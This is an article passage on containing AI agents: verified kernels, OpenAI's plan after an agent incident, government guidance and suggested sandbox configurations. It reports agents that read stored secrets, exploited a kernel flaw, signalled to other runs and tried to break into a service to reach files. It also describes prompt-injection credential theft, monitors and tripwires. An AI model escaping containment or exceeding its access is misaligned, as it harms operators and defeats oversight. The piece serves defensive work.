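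A verified kernel is a more ambitious answer. In 2009 researchers proved that the C code of seL4, a very small kernel, matches its formal specification. Researchers later extended the proofs to the compiled code on some processors and proved that the specification keeps programs isolated from one another. seL4 is about as close as anyone has come to meeting Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

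The proofs still hold only if the processor works as described, and the 2009 proof also required the compiler, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code to be correct. The proofs don't rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns a secret from how long another's work takes. Devices that can write directly to memory need separate restrictions.

A coding agent also couldn't do much on seL4 alone, since seL4 provides no filesystem or network software, so the operator would have to run Linux in a virtual machine on top. The kernel's proofs would help keep that machine separate from others, but they wouldn't cover Linux, the programs that emulate its devices or the service that carries its network traffic. Artifactory would have been just as dangerous on a verified kernel, because the agents had permission to use it. As with the proofs about eBPF, AI may make verification much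 less work, but somebody still has to decide what the agent should be allowed to reach.

### OpenAI's plan after July

OpenAI's August plan assumes that an agent may take over a sandbox, a supporting service or a whole machine. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. High-risk work may use only a cached internet service, and technical controls are meant to stop an agent from creating new routes out. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

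The company is adding sensors to host machines and setting up tripwires, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. It also plans to have its own models attack its research environment continually. This is sensible because the models may find gaps that a one-time review misses, including those introduced by later changes to the system.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company now requires monitoring of written reasoning when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. It requires the same monitoring for all tool use by its Astra-class models. After a severe alert, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

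That rule could have made a big difference on 19 July, because the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets and used the kernel flaw more than two hours after the alert. This assumes the alert would have counted as severe and the pause would have worked promptly.

OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure during an ExploitGym evaluation. Even so, a few agents among tens of thousands might still try. Monitoring written reasoning is also limited, because it works best when a model writes its plans down openly, as the July agents did.

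Much of the plan was still in progress in August, including tools for halting an evaluation across the company. OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the new safeguards.

### What public bodies recommend

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced the six-agency guidance on 1 May, before the OpenAI incident. The guidance recommends overlapping layers, separate identities for agents, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. It also advises using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Companies already go well beyond that limit. Anthropic, for example, says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services.

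The NCSC's interim advice followed in August, after several incidents with AI agents. It rates network restrictions on a four-level scale, from unrestricted access to no outside access with a model that runs locally. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware. These scales are more useful than a count of layers because they describe what the agent can still reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also advises organisations to separate the agent, its supporting systems and the service that runs its model where possible.

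ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage from an incident involving agents with open internet access. ICAEW adds that vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. This advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 93% approval rate, or with the responders at OpenAI who noticed the agents' activity in June and let the evaluation continue. People are probably more useful for investigating a few serious alerts than for approving hundreds of small requests.

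More detailed US guidance may follow. In a January notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government asked for examples and recommendations on securing AI agents, partly to help it write technical guidelines.

### A configuration for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in its payment software. The agent has to read code from outside the company, so prompt injection is a serious risk. Published recommendations would support the following set-up.

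| Part | Setting |
| --- | --- |
| Kernel | Run the agent, the code editor and all their helper programs in a virtual machine or microVM |
| Files | Share only the project folder, and stop the agent from changing settings files, even there |
| Network | Block everything except listed addresses, with a further set of controls outside the virtual machine |
| Credentials | Give the agent its own identity, and have a proxy add short-lived credentials to its requests |
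| Logs | Store them where the agent can't change them |
| Exceptions | Ask a person every time, without remembering earlier approvals |
| Lifetime | Delete the virtual machine after each task, or rebuild it weekly |

Most of these settings come from NVIDIA. The outer network controls follow OpenAI's plan, the advice on identity and the proxy comes from the NCSC, and the rule about logs from the six agencies.

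Settings files need special protection because some contain commands that run automatically, sometimes outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed a flaw of this kind in Claude Code. If a developer opened a project prepared by an attacker, the project's settings could run the attacker's commands before Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder.

If a poisoned web page tells the agent to steal the developer's cloud credentials, the agent won't find them in the virtual machine and can't connect to the attacker's server. If it exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel, it gains control of a machine that contains one project and will soon be deleted. To steal the credentials, it would still need a flaw in the virtual machine software or the host, and a way past the outer network controls.

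The agent could still put malicious code in the project, and a developer might later run that code outside the sandbox. Someone therefore has to review the agent's changes before they leave the sandbox. The agent could also publish the company's code through an approved hosting site, unless the proxy limits it to the company's own account.

NVIDIA treats limits on network access, writing outside the project and changing settings as mandatory, but only recommends virtualization. After OpenAI's October search, that seems too lenient for an agent that reads untrusted material. A separate kernel adds little delay compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

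### A configuration for a cyber-capable model under evaluation

A model under evaluation for its hacking ability needs a much stricter arrangement, because its task is to attack software. The NCSC's strongest recommendation for high-risk work is a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance. That environment would have no service like Artifactory to fetch packages from the internet. If the agent needs another package, it can ask for it. Keirstead, an outside expert, told The Stack that people or other agents outside the environment should fetch the package and put it in a read-only location.

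Keirstead also says that high-security tests normally use a hardware data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. An inward diode could deliver packages and kernel updates without letting the agent send anything out. The evaluators would need another way to get results, such as a second diode leading to a machine that only stores them.

Each run should have its own virtual machine, as OpenAI now requires for high-risk code. The virtual machine should run on dedicated hardware, as at the top of the NCSC's scale. A large model may itself need many machines. The evaluators could follow both the NCSC's scale and its advice on separation by running the model inside the disconnected network but on separate hardware from the sandbox, with a connection that carries only the model's instructions and replies. They should record those exchanges on the model's side, out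 of reach of an agent that gains root in the sandbox.

The environment should contain no real credentials. Runs also shouldn't share a writable service, because an agent that found a flaw could use it to tell agents in other runs, as agents did in July.

Before the first run, evaluators should have another model try to break out, as OpenAI plans to do regularly. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch. Responders should follow the 30-minute rule and be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model, as well as stop its program.

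This arrangement is expensive, slows down research and excludes tests that need the live internet. But most of its layers don't depend on the kernel that the agent is attacking. If the agent escapes its virtual machine and takes over the host, it controls a machine that does no other work, holds no useful passwords and has no route to the internet.

Disconnecting an agent can put files it needs out of reach and lead it to attack other systems. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't reach, and the agent tried to break into Artifactory to get them. Evaluators should check that an agent can complete its tasks with the materials supplied. They often can't know in advance whether an exploit-writing task is possible, so the agent also needs an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI says it is now training its models to ask for clarification or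 stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.
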